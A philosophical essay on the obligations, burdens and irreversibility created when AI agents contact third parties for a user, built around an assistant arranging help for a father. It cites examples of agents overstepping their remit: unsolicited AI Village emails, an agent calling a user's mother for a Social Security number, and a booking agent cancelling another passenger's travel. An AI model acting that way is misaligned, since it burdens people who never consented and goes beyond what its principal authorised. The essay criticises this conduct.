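A thank-you note that ends with "no reply needed" creates very little obligation. The recipient has to read it to learn that she needn't do anything, and she may feel that she ought to say something nice back, but the sender has explicitly let her off. A reply can create further obligations. When Guido van Rossum answered his thank-you email with "Stop", he gave the AI Village a clear reason to leave him alone, although the email hadn't really obliged him to answer.

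News of a danger can create an obligation even when it comes without a request. Suppose the father is at home after his operation and doesn't answer the phone all Saturday morning. The assistant tells the neighbour that he isn't answering and may have fallen, but asks nothing of her. Most people would think that she should now knock on his door or ring someone who can. This obligation is much stronger than any created by the request to look in on Friday, which she could have declined because she had choir practice.

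If he has fallen, the message gives her a reason in Enoch's epistemic sense, because he already needed help before she received it. Nobody could blame her for staying in her kitchen before she knew, but the message makes her answerable for what she does next. She still had to go and look, even if it turns out that he had only unplugged the phone.

The law requires some people to act on what they learn. Section 15630 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code, which covers the abuse of residents aged 65 and over, makes carers, health practitioners, clergy and various officials *mandated reporters*. Mandated reporters who learn of abuse or neglect through their work, or reasonably suspect it, must report it as soon as practicably possible. If they report by telephone, they must follow up with a written or online report within two working days. Failing to report is a misdemeanour punishable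 by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

Suppose the father is 78 and lives in California. The assistant emails a nurse at his doctor's practice to ask for an early appointment and, to explain the hurry, mentions that the father's lodger has been taking his pension without permission. The assistant wanted only an appointment, but if its email gives the nurse reasonable grounds to suspect financial abuse, she now has a legal duty to report it. This is triggering in Enoch's strict sense, because the statute already required her to report abuse if she knew of or suspected it, and the email met that condition. The nurse can't decline the duty, and the assistant can't release her from it by adding "please keep this between us".

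Telling someone something can also give them a duty to keep quiet. Someone who says yes to "Can you keep a secret?" has made a promise. The neighbour had no chance to say yes or no, because the assistant's first letter told her about the father's operation. She still probably shouldn't mention it in the corner shop. She already had a reason not to spread other people's medical news, and the letter made that reason apply to the father's operation.

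An agent therefore can't avoid burdening people just by leaving out the request. The email to the nurse was a routine booking except for one sentence of background, and that sentence created a heavier duty than any earlier message.

### What the principal and the agent owe

Suppose the neighbour agrees to look in on the father and gives up her Friday choir practice. On Thursday the surgeon postpones the operation. Somebody should tell her, but it isn't obvious who.

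Under a principle in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, someone who has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent significant loss from that expectation. A missed choir practice is hardly a significant loss, but the neighbour might have cancelled a weekend away. If the assistant can have obligations, the principle clearly applies to it. The woman didn't lead the neighbour to expect anything herself. She may have been negligent if she gave the assistant her address book and a loosely worded task, but perhaps she had no reason to think it would write to strangers.

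Even if the woman did nothing wrong, she can't ignore the letter once she finds out about it. The neighbour believes she is doing the woman a favour, and if the woman keeps quiet, she takes advantage of a belief she knows to be false. So she should tell the neighbour about the postponement, correct anything the assistant got wrong, pay for any groceries the neighbour has bought, and thank her. Whether the law would hold the woman to what the assistant said is a separate question.

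The woman may not be free to withdraw her request either. Mossé mentions the possibility that someone who asks others to do something owes it to them not to release them once they have put significant effort into it. If the neighbour has already cooked the father a week's worth of dinners, the woman can't reasonably write back that they've found a carer and no longer need the food.

The assistant should tell the neighbour whom it works for and that the letter was its own idea, so the neighbour doesn't mistake it for a personal appeal from the woman. It should also tell the woman what it has sent and pass on the neighbour's answers. Otherwise the woman will have obligations she doesn't know about, and she'll learn of them when the neighbour rings to ask why nobody was home.

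A human assistant who had written to the neighbour without permission could at least apologise to her and pay for the groceries. An AI system usually has no money, and many people would give its apology little weight, so the principal or whoever runs the system has to deal with more of the consequences. Binksmith, for example, had to explain the Christmas emails in public.

### The freedom to say no

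Someone might object that most of these obligations are weak. The neighbour can say she's busy. Khokhar (2022), in *Address and Response*, argues that requests create only "weakish" obligations, which make people accountable to each other but still leave the recipient significant discretion about whether to comply. Lewis doesn't think requests create obligations at all. If a polite no is enough to end these obligations, it may seem fussy to count them as a drawback of contact.

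The usual reply is that the recipient must now do something even to decline. Before the letter, the neighbour could spend Friday at choir practice without explaining herself. Now she has to consider whether her reasons are good enough and find a way to say no to people whose father lives next door.

This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the obligation is large. "Sorry, I can't on Friday" takes ten seconds to write, and most people would think it discharges whatever she owed. Nobody owes even that much to a sender who has written to 500 people at once. How hard it is to say no depends mostly on who is asking and on the relationship between the two people. Khokhar gives the example of a man who asks his female subordinate for a backrub at work and truthfully tells her she is free to decline. He wrongs her by asking, and she can't undo that by declining.

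The objection also applies only to requests. The nurse can't decline to report the lodger, and the neighbour can't say she's busy when the father may be lying on the floor. The woman still has to tell the neighbour about the postponement, even though she never wanted the neighbour's help.

### The daughter and the carer

Suppose the assistant writes to the father's estranged daughter instead of the neighbour, telling her about the operation and asking whether she could stay with him for a week. On Mossé's account, a mere acquaintance who asks someone to look after a pet for a week treats that person as having a friend's duties, and in effect invites them to become a friend. The assistant likewise treats the daughter as someone who still has a daughter's duties. If she agrees, she takes up some of those duties again, and if she refuses, she may feel that she is rejecting them as well as the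 week's stay.

The obligations that this letter would plausibly create are quite unlike those that come with booking a paid carer through an agency:

| Who has the obligation | Letter to the estranged daughter | Booking the carer |
|---|---|---|
| The person contacted | To consider the letter and probably answer it; to be discreet about the operation; perhaps to help | To turn up and do the agreed work; to keep the father's affairs private; in California, to report suspected abuse or neglect |
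| The woman | To tell her sister that the letter wasn't her idea; to let her know how the operation went; to make good her costs if she acts on the letter | To pay; to be truthful about her father's condition; to give notice if she cancels |
| The assistant | To tell the woman that it has written; to pass on the reply | To confirm the times; to pass on any changes |
| The father | Perhaps to respond to a daughter he hasn't spoken to for years | To let the carer in and treat her decently |

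The obligations in the carer's column are firmer, and a court could enforce some of them, but booking her is still only a means. So an agent can create serious obligations without setting an end.

The obligations created by the letter are weaker than those in the agency's terms, but their limits are much vaguer. The terms specify what the carer must do and what it costs to cancel, whereas nobody can say exactly what the daughter now owes her father, or how much the woman owes a sister who has offered to come. The instruction to arrange help also gives the assistant no guidance on how to weigh these obligations.

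The two sets of obligations also end differently. If the surgeon cancels the operation for good, the assistant can end its obligations to the carer by cancelling the booking and paying the fee. But the daughter may already have bought a train ticket and written back with questions about her father, and somebody still has to answer her. If the assistant keeps writing to her, it might seem to be seeking a reconciliation when it is only replying to her letters.

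## Imposing on people who have not agreed

The estranged daughter has a train ticket and a list of questions because of a letter she never asked for. *Unilateral imposition* means placing a duty or burden on someone by one's own act, without that person's consent. Philosophers have argued about it most fully in the debate over how someone can come to own something that nobody owned before.

A farmer might fence a field that nobody owns, plant turnips and call it his without asking any of the villagers. They could walk across the field before, but now they would have to go round it.

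### The farmer's fence

Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, sets out the objection to the farmer roughly as follows.

1. Moral equals have no power to impose obligations on one another without consent.
2. The power to make a field one's own without asking is a power to impose obligations, because everybody else must then keep off it.
3. So nobody has the power to make a field their own without asking.

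The first line of argument relies on the idea that no one has natural authority over anyone else. Van der Vossen explains in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* that if Andy had such authority over Beth, he could give himself new rights whenever he liked, and so give her new duties. She would be free to move around only for as long as it suited him, and her rights against him would be worthless because he could always curtail them. Kant thought that a unilateral will "cannot put others under an obligation they would not otherwise have", and concluded that people can rightfully acquire property only under laws that unite the wills of all.

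The second line seems only to describe what owning a field involves, because the farmer wouldn't own much if the villagers could still graze their goats there.

Showing that the villagers are no worse off would not answer the objection. Sazonov (2024), in *The entrepreneurial theory of ownership*, points out that the complaint is about one person's power over another, which remains even if the duties are light and everyone ends up richer.

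The argument that equals can't put each other under obligations without consent rules out too much. A stranger who asks a woman the time seems to put her under a slight obligation to tell him, or at least to say that she has no watch. If such obligations required consent, nobody could ask anybody anything, even for permission to ask, because that request also seems to call for an answer.

### Old duties and new ones

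Van der Vossen answers the objection by distinguishing three things that it conflates. In *duty-alteration*, someone changes the facts to which an existing duty applies. For example, Andy used to shave his head and now lets his hair grow. Beth mustn't touch his hair without his permission, but this is just her old duty not to touch Andy. In *duty-activation*, someone calls on an existing background duty, as when Andy withdraws the permission he once gave Beth to touch him. In *duty-creation*, someone imposes an entirely new requirement on another person simply by willing it.

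According to van der Vossen, only creating duties for other people offends against equality, and nobody has the power to create them. He can't, for example, oblige people to read his papers, meet him for coffee or help around his house.

He then argues that the fence is like the hair. On his view, each of us already has a conditional duty to respect a thing as another person's property if that person appropriates it in the right way. This duty existed before the fence did, and the farmer only makes its condition true.

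Van der Vossen accepts that the conditional duty needs its own justification, and for property he appeals to people's interests in securing food and shelter and in controlling the materials their projects require. Without that requirement, it seems anybody could defend an imposition by claiming a conditional duty. An author might claim, for example, that people have always had a duty to read a paper if its author sends it to them, but an author's interest in being read is surely too weak to justify such a duty.

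This account works well for many messages. The assistant's warning that the father may have fallen counts as duty-alteration. If the neighbour had once promised the woman to help out after the operation, asking her to come on Friday would activate that promise. Van Rossum's "Stop" also imposed a duty on the senders without their consent, but van der Vossen treats requests for privacy as calling on a duty that people already have. The thank-you email gave Pike no duty, since nobody has a standing duty to hear out admirers. But he still had to deal with it, and that burden can be an imposition without being a duty.

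Spafford argues that putting up the fence differs from growing the hair. Beth was forbidden to touch Andy's hair even when he was bald, so by growing it he added nothing to what she must or mustn't do. The villagers, however, were allowed to cross the field yesterday and aren't today. Spafford therefore suggests that defenders of equality should object to a different power, the power to burden people with requirements they wouldn't otherwise have had.

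He considers the reply that Andy's hair takes up space, so Beth may no longer move her hand through air that used to be empty. He answers that moving her hand through empty air and brushing against Andy's hair are different actions. The first has become impossible there, and the second was always forbidden.

Spafford's revised objection applies to more messages than it should. If the assistant hadn't warned the neighbour on Saturday, she wouldn't have had to knock. Spafford could reply that the warning only revealed a requirement she already had. But that reply doesn't work if the father had merely unplugged the phone. Even then, it would be odd to say that the assistant had failed to treat her as an equal.

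Sazonov also thinks that what matters to Beth is how many actions a duty rules out, not whether it is new or an old duty that has grown. She couldn't touch Andy's hair before he grew it and she mustn't touch it now, so she has lost nothing, whereas the villagers have lost a short cut.

Fences and letters differ in how much they require other people to do. Duties to respect hair or property are mostly duties to leave things alone, so people can comply with thousands of them without doing anything. A letter that asks for something calls for an act, which takes time from something else. Writing "sorry, I can't" ten times a day would be a nuisance even if each letter were reasonable.

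An unfinished draft, *Mine Alone?*, objects to one person putting himself in charge of others without anyone else taking part, rather than to the newness of the duties. I think this best explains why putting up a fence is more troubling than sending a letter. Once the fence is up, the farmer decides who may cross the field, while someone who writes to the neighbour gets at most an answer. The sender becomes more like the farmer if he won't accept a refusal, or if he is the neighbour's boss.

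In *Without Consent*, Breakey (2009) argues that imposing duties on people who haven't agreed isn't strange, because we do it regularly. Someone who picks up an apple, takes shelter in an empty hut or makes a will changes what other people may do, and doesn't consult them first. Breakey offers criteria for telling reasonable powers of this kind from worrying ones. Messages need similar criteria, since they vary too much for a blanket rule. It should matter whether the recipient already had some reason to do what the message calls for, how much of her day it would take, whether a refusal would end the matter, and whether she could ask the same in return. A neighbour's request to take in a parcel does well on all of these criteria, and much better than the letter asking the estranged daughter to stay for a week.

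This debate supports part of the argument that outreach sets ends. The woman's goal can't by itself entitle anyone to the neighbour's Friday evening, so choosing whom to involve usually involves a value judgment. But the debate doesn't show that the assistant sets an end by making that choice, because it's possible to impose on people without adopting a new end. The farmer imposes on a whole village, though his only goal is to get turnips.

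### Could she share the end?

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* more directly links imposing on people to questions about ends. Kant says that we must never treat people merely as means, but always at the same time as ends in themselves. We may still use people as means, as passengers use a bus driver. It is hard to say when someone is being used *merely* as a means.

Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't (4:429–430 in the standard numbering). Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way, and so can't share the end of the action.

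Christine Korsgaard, in "The Right to Lie" (1986), takes the word "cannot" literally. A generous lender might have been willing to give the money away, but the borrower has hidden what is going on, so the lender cannot decide whether to contribute to the borrower's end. Coercion also takes that decision away. Onora O'Neill, in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), emphasizes refusal, arguing that people can genuinely consent to a proposal only if they could have turned it down.

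Asking the neighbour passes this test if the assistant tells her truthfully that the father needs company on Friday and leaves her free to say no. But suppose the assistant wants her to keep an eye on the lodger, and asks her to "drop in for a chat" because she would refuse to spy on him. She can't share an end that the assistant is hiding from her. The same problem arises with the estranged daughter if the assistant asks her for a week's help while secretly working towards a reconciliation.

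On this test, whether an agent may use someone as a helper depends on ends, because the agent has to know what it is asking her to contribute to and be able to tell her. Using a bus requires neither. But the test limits which means the agent may use, and the agent can respect that limit without adopting a new end. If it can't honestly ask the neighbour to watch the lodger, it can look for somebody else.

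The strongest support for the view that outreach sets ends comes from Kant's further claim that if a person is an end in herself, others must make her ends their own as far as possible. An agent that treats the neighbour properly would then have to make her ends, such as singing in her choir, partly its own. However, Kant thinks we owe this to everybody, so if an AI system or a human assistant has this duty, it existed before the assistant chose the neighbour. Choosing her only affects how the duty applies.

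The test itself also faces a serious objection, because nobody can agree to a first message before receiving it. If the test requires that people be able to refuse the message itself, it forbids all unsolicited contact, including asking for directions. If it requires only that they could have agreed to messages of this sort, almost any honest message passes. Some programmers would be delighted by a thank-you note from an AI system, so it is possible to agree to one, although Pike did not.

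I think this objection succeeds against using the test to decide whom to contact. The test is good at ruling out tricks and threats, but it gives an honest agent very little help in choosing between the neighbour and the agency. O'Neill's emphasis on refusal is still useful, because people who are free to refuse can still find refusing unpleasant. Economists have tried to measure how unpleasant they find it.

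### What it costs to be asked

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago between April and October 2008. The fundraisers collected for either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that most people didn't know. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick. The warning should lead people who enjoy giving to make sure they are home, and people who give only because they hate saying no to avoid the fundraiser.

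On balance, people used the flyer to avoid the fundraiser. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the box reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital, from 7%, and by 40% for the other charity, from 5%. Almost all the lost donations were $10 or less.

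Only one household out of 7,668 sent a cheque or donated online, which suggests that people were not just saving time. If they had been, those who wanted to give should have donated in one of these ways.

To estimate the costs in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues combined these results with a second experiment that offered 11,900 households varying pay for completing surveys. Saying no in person cost people the equivalent of $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the unfamiliar charity, though the second estimate is only marginally significant. Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents net. A visit for the other charity left a household 44 cents worse off and raised nothing net.

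The better-liked charity did more damage because people found it harder to refuse. An assistant looking for help could run into the same problem, since the neighbour who is fondest of the father is the most likely to say yes and may also suffer most from saying no.

Supermarket shoppers have an easier way to avoid being asked. For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) worked with the Salvation Army at Christmas and put bell-ringers at one or both of a shop's main entrances. Some only rang the bell, while others also said "please give". In a 2011 version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues observed more than 17,000 passings over four days and report that the spoken request raised donations by 75%. They also put avoidance of the spoken request at between 26.2% and 32.6%, while hardly anyone avoided a bell-ringer who didn't speak.

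They doubt that this reveals "pernicious social costs of fundraising". On their interpretation, shoppers avoid a direct appeal because they know it will arouse their empathy and make them give. This would be more like avoiding a bakery while on a diet than like avoiding a bully. The door-to-door results seem to me to fit social pressure better, because the box eliminated small gifts but didn't affect large ones. But on either interpretation, many people would rather not be asked, and someone who asks them anyway overrides that preference.

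Spammers pay almost nothing per message, but the costs to others add up. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in around $200 million worldwide, so about $100 is lost for every dollar of revenue. In a working-paper version, they calculate that this ratio is at least 100 times as high as for car pollution and three times as high as for car theft.

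These are rough figures. The abstract gives the $20 billion as an American cost, but a passage from the paper quoted by the New Statesman calls it worldwide. The passage mentions time spent sorting through adverts, important messages that end up in the junk folder, spam filters, and mail servers that need more than five times the capacity they otherwise would. Much of this cost arises even if nobody reads the spam.

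None of these studies measures the burden of receiving a message from an AI agent. At the door, people had to disappoint someone standing in front of them, and it may be much easier to ignore a machine. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), the economists behind the Chicago experiment conjecture that their results extend to phone appeals but less so to low-pressure approaches such as letters. But an AI agent can write to people almost as cheaply as a spammer can, and tailor each message so that it is harder to filter out. The total burden could therefore be large even if each message is easy to refuse.

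The fundraising studies would also miss Pike's complaint, since the email gave him nothing to refuse.

DellaVigna and colleagues suggest giving households a chance to opt out, which would reduce or remove their losses and might raise more money. This is easy when a notice can be hung on a doorknob. An advance warning by email would itself be an unsolicited message, so people would need somewhere to say that they don't want to hear from agents, and agents would have to check there first.

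### Invitations and addresses

An agent that has found somebody's phone number may have any of three quite different grounds for using it.

- **Consent.** The person has agreed to this kind of contact. Brownsword (2007) covers what adequate consent requires: someone with the capacity to decide must make an unforced and informed choice and signal it clearly, and the permission must cover the act in question.
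- **Implied invitation.** The person has done something that, by a convention both sides know about, welcomes certain contact. A care agency that publishes its number invites calls from people who need a carer.
- **Reachability.** The agent knows how to get through to the person, and that is all.

The law of battery relies on a similar distinction. Archard (2014), in *Informed Consent*, explains that in English common law any touch without consent, however slight, may in principle be battery. The law treats people as implicitly consenting to the everyday bumps of city life, but not to a stranger taking a swab from them, though a quick swab might well be gentler than a collision on a crowded platform. The collision is therefore acceptable not only because it does little harm but also because, like being asked for directions, it is part of getting about in a city.

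Implied invitations have limits for the same reason. *Mine Alone?* argues that even tacit consent requires an act or omission that people can recognise as consent, and that it's hard to see how they could recognise it without a shared practice. People who publish a business number know roughly what calls to expect. A programmer whose address is in the record of a code change, as Pike's was, might reasonably expect a question about the code. But no convention treats contributing to Go as an invitation for strangers to send appreciations of one's career, so the fact that Pike could be reached did not mean he had agreed to receive one.

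In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at Cambridge, describes a harder case, in which one user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Bhatt says that the employees who answered had never agreed to take part in a survey. That is true, but restaurants publish their numbers partly so that people can ask what is in the food, and each restaurant got an ordinary question. I don't think one such call goes beyond what restaurants invite. The trouble would start if every diner's agent called 80 restaurants before dinner, because restaurants publish their numbers on the assumption that a caller will tire after three or four calls.

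Bhatt also imagines an agent that needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. It knows that the user's mother has the number and usually picks up, so it calls her. The agent, Bhatt writes, "optimizes not for consent but for latency". The mother answers because it might be her child. She has agreed to be reachable for her child, but not to be a backup source of data for her child's software.

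### Signing up and being left out

Some people do agree to be contacted by AI agents. Bhatt describes RentAHuman, a start-up through which agents can book people for jobs such as photographing a school building, putting up signs on a college campus or trying a new restaurant and reporting on the food. Someone who signs up has invited contact from agents, which Pike hadn't. An agent that hires that person through the service needs much less justification than one that emails a stranger with the same request.

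Workers who sign up still need protections. Bhatt wants them to know when an AI agent is directing them, to have a guaranteed minimum rate of pay, and to be able to refuse tasks that are unsafe or invade privacy. Brownsword's conditions support telling workers about the agent, because people who don't know who or what is instructing them haven't made an informed choice. A worker also can't consent on other people's behalf. If an agent hires her to ask the neighbour how the father is doing, her consent doesn't cover the neighbour.

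Public documents about AI agents often mention effects on people in the neighbour's position, but they rarely explain clearly how anyone could challenge an agent's action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation and governance frameworks. Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties, and another 15 partly showed them. Only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and get it reviewed, and that document was about contestable AI design in general, not a working agent.

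The documents that mentioned effects on customers or co-workers usually did not cover how those people would find out or object. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete technical log, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get the mistake corrected.

Shi and DiFranzo studied documents, and some of the systems may have safeguards that their documents don't mention. Many of the research papers were also about something else, such as how well an agent performs. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, and only one person did the main coding. Still, a route for objections was hard to find even in documents chosen for their unusually good detail about how agents run.

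They suggest that an affected person may need to know only what the agent did that involved her, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected. The assistant could fit this into a few lines at the bottom of its letter to the neighbour. She would then know where to complain, but by the time she read them she would already know about the operation.

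## Contact that cannot be undone

Suppose the assistant tells the neighbour about the father's operation and asks her to look in on Friday, then changes its mind an hour later. It can ask her to disregard the message, and she can skip Friday's visit, but she will still know about the operation.

Contact often can't be reversed, which is the third feature in the argument that outreach sets ends. How far this is true depends on what the message has done. A retraction can leave in place what the recipient knows, what she now thinks of the principal, what she has already done because of the message, and any official procedure that has started.

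### What a retraction leaves behind

Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back, and an agent can give it away without noticing. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that a user has told to book a table. It gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it moves on to another that the user might have preferred anyway. The first restaurant still has the address, even though there is no booking to cancel. The example is a plausible illustration from a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, not a recorded incident.

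Withdrawing permission halfway through a task may not help. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a second agent already working on part of the task may carry on as if it still had consent, and that the companies it dealt with may already have stored the data.

The booking agent could have avoided the problem by asking whether there was a table before it gave an address. The woman's assistant can likewise start by asking three care agencies whether they are free next week, which reveals almost nothing about the father. If it starts with his name, address and diagnosis, two companies that will never work for him will know that a frail man is about to be at home alone.

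An agent can also leave things out of a message it has to send. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from OpenAI's latest rules for the models behind ChatGPT. A user who has privately mentioned her pregnancy asks for an email to colleagues about changing restaurants. The email should mention only dietary restrictions.

The recipient's opinion of the principal can change again, but a retraction may make it worse. If the estranged daughter reads on Monday that her father is having an operation and would be glad of her help, and on Tuesday that she should ignore Monday's email, she may well think her sister is shutting her out again. The assistant might do less damage by explaining what happened, but then she'd learn that her sister hadn't thought of writing to her at all.

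A prompt retraction works best on the third item, what people do in reliance on a message. If it reaches the daughter before she buys her train ticket, it prevents the loss. Paying people for a loss afterwards is often the decent thing to do, but it doesn't put them back where they were. A day later, somebody can still refund her ticket, but she can't get back the afternoon she spent arranging time off work.

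Whether an official procedure can be stopped depends on who controls it. A café can normally withdraw its application for an outdoor seating permit. But if the assistant tells social services that the father isn't coping, and then says that it exaggerated, social services decide whether to drop the matter. They may reasonably want to visit him anyway, since people sometimes withdraw true reports under pressure.

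One message rarely does all four. The thank-you email to Rob Pike contained little he didn't know, gave him nothing to rely on and started no procedure. Its lasting effect was on what he thought of the people responsible. Booking a carer passes on private information and leads the agency to turn other clients away, but a cancellation fee covers most of that.

### What it is worth to wait

There may be a reason to put off an act that can't be reversed. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked this out for environmental decisions, such as whether to develop a wild area. If a government floods a valley for a dam, it can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. If it will know more by then about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.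 Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*. It exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to the letter to the daughter. Suppose telling her has a value of +10 if the father would welcome it, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if he would not, which has a probability of 0.4. Not telling her has a value of 0. The assistant can write to her now or ask him first, which subtracts 1 for the delay.

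- **Telling her now:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Asking him first:** 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

The loss of 10 has disappeared from the second line because, if he says no, the assistant doesn't write.

The quasi-option value is the value of the chance to learn, measured by comparing asking with a delay in which the assistant learns nothing. After such a delay, the assistant would face the same odds, and its best choice would be to tell her, which is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Waiting and getting his answer is worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 4. After subtracting the delay cost of 1, asking is worth 3 more than telling her straight away.

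The advantage of asking depends on the letter being irreversible. If the assistant could erase the daughter's memory of the news and the father's knowledge that she had heard it, it could tell her at once and undo this if he objected. That would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, more than asking.

It also depends on getting a real answer. Jenkins and colleagues warn against seeking consent at every step, because cookie banners have taught people to click "accept" without reading. If the assistant has already asked the father nine questions that morning, he may say yes to the tenth just to end the questions, and the assistant would have delayed the task without learning anything. Jenkins and colleagues regard it as an open question when an agent should stop to ask. The calculation suggests that, in principle, an agent should ask when the quasi-option value exceeds the burden of asking, but the agent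 would need some idea of both.

With these stakes, asking him first is the best option when the probability that he would welcome the message is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1 the assistant should drop the idea, and above 0.9 it should write without asking.

### Whose gains and losses

So far the 10s have stood for how things would go for the father. But he isn't the only person affected, and the result is different if the assistant counts the others.

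The daughter may want to know that her father is in hospital whether or not he wants her to know. Suppose being told is worth 8 to her. Telling her now is then worth 2 + 8 = 10. If the assistant asks him first, she hears only if he agrees, and the total is 0.6 × (10 + 8) − 1 = 9.8, so telling her now is slightly better.

The woman has something at stake too. Suppose that any contact with her sister leads to a family row, which counts as a loss of 5 for her. The value of telling her sister then falls to 5, while the value of asking first falls only to 6.8, so the assistant should ask after all. The probabilities and the father's feelings are the same in all three versions. The advice changed twice because the assistant changed whose interests it counted.

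It would also have to decide whether these should be added up at all. Many people think that a man's medical news is his to share, so his objection would settle the matter however much his daughter wanted to know. On that view, it is a mistake to weigh her 8 against his 10.

The value judgment comes here, before any calculation. The instruction "Arrange help for my father" leaves open whose interests count and how much, and better forecasting wouldn't settle that. OpenAI accepts the general point in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its account of how it writes rules for its models: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

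Irreversibility makes a bad weighting more harmful, but it isn't the source of the value judgment. If the woman had told the assistant to do whatever her father wants, the letter would be just as irreversible, but the assistant would only need to estimate the odds.

### Rules for AI agents

AI developers who publish guidance on agents already class a sent email as hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another, lists reversibility among eleven characteristics of a task. It counts sending an external email as irreversible, like executing a financial trade or deleting a database, but drafting one as reversible.

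For irreversible tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards and "steeper authority gradients", which presumably means that the agent should have much less authority than whoever gives it the task. But they also note that in aviation, where the term comes from, large differences in rank led to errors by getting in the way of communication, and that a junior person may keep quiet about a doubtful instruction. An agent with little authority is less likely to send a foolish email on its own initiative, but it may also be less likely to object when somebody tells it to send one.

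OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists sending emails among the side effects that an assistant should minimise, especially if they are irreversible. The assistant should prefer steps that disturb users and non-users as little as possible and, where possible, that it can reverse itself. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup, do a dry run, or write down how to reverse what it has done.

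These precautions work better for files than for people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. A letter can't be taken back once the daughter has read it. The closest thing to a dry run is a draft that the woman can read before the letter is sent.

In its March 2026 account of the rules, OpenAI describes reversibility as one consideration to balance against others, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. The calculation does roughly the same by subtracting 1 for delay.

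On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a change that bears directly on contact with outsiders. The section on side effects used to be a "root" rule, which no user could override, and is now a "user-level" rule, which a user can override by saying so. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals.

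thezvi is sad about the demotion, though he passes on an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. Under the 2025 rules, for example, the user and the assistant could agree in advance on which side effects were acceptable. When the only thing at risk is the user's own files, it seems right that the user should decide. It is less obviously right for messages. To the extent that the rule protects non-users, as the 2025 version did, the woman can now waive a protection that exists partly for her sister.

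A related instruction, which remains at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This is sensible for email in particular, because an agent that mistakes its task for a simulation may be writing to a real person.

In the new version, OpenAI also gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

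OpenAI is writing about users, and the father isn't the assistant's user, but the principle is still hard to reconcile with the calculation. At a probability of 0.95, the calculation favors writing to the daughter without asking the father, even though he hasn't agreed to anything. Someone who thinks he is entitled to decide, and not merely to get the outcome he would have chosen, will want the assistant to ask him even when it is almost sure of the answer. The calculation leaves out that entitlement unless someone adds a term for it.

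### Buses can't be unridden either

A sceptic might object that irreversibility can't be what makes contacting people special, because every act is irreversible in some respect. A bus passenger, for example, can't get back the ten minutes the ride took. OpenAI's 2025 list of side effects ended by noting that even generating text may use up the user's time and money.

The objection is right that no clear line separates reversible from irreversible acts. Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as a matter of degree, and the calculation can do the same by counting the harm that remains after somebody has done their best to put things right. Suppose that a full explanation and an apology would reduce the father's loss from 10 to 2. Telling the daughter now would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly better than asking. With these numbers, asking is worth the delay only if more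 than a quarter of the original harm would remain.

By this measure, a wasted bus fare is trivial, and so is a call to a care agency that turns out to be full. The letter to the daughter is more serious, because the father would mind her knowing, and she would still know after an apology. The sceptic has shown that some outreach is about as reversible as catching a bus, and an agent has no special reason to hesitate over it, but the worry was always about contact like the letter.

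### When silence can't be undone

The case for waiting depends on the assistant still being able to write later. The government can still build the dam next year, but opportunities to tell people things often expire.

The result changes if the operation is dangerous and takes place tomorrow morning. The daughter lives abroad, and the last flight that would get her there in time leaves tonight. The father is having tests, and nobody can reach him until late in the evening. If the harm from the delay is now 5 instead of 1, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1, while telling her now is still worth 2. Telling her now is better whenever that harm is greater than 4, the quasi-option value from before.

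In this version both choices are irreversible, so an agent that looks for a reversible option won't find one. If the assistant writes, the father can't make his daughter forget the message, and if it doesn't, she may never see him again.

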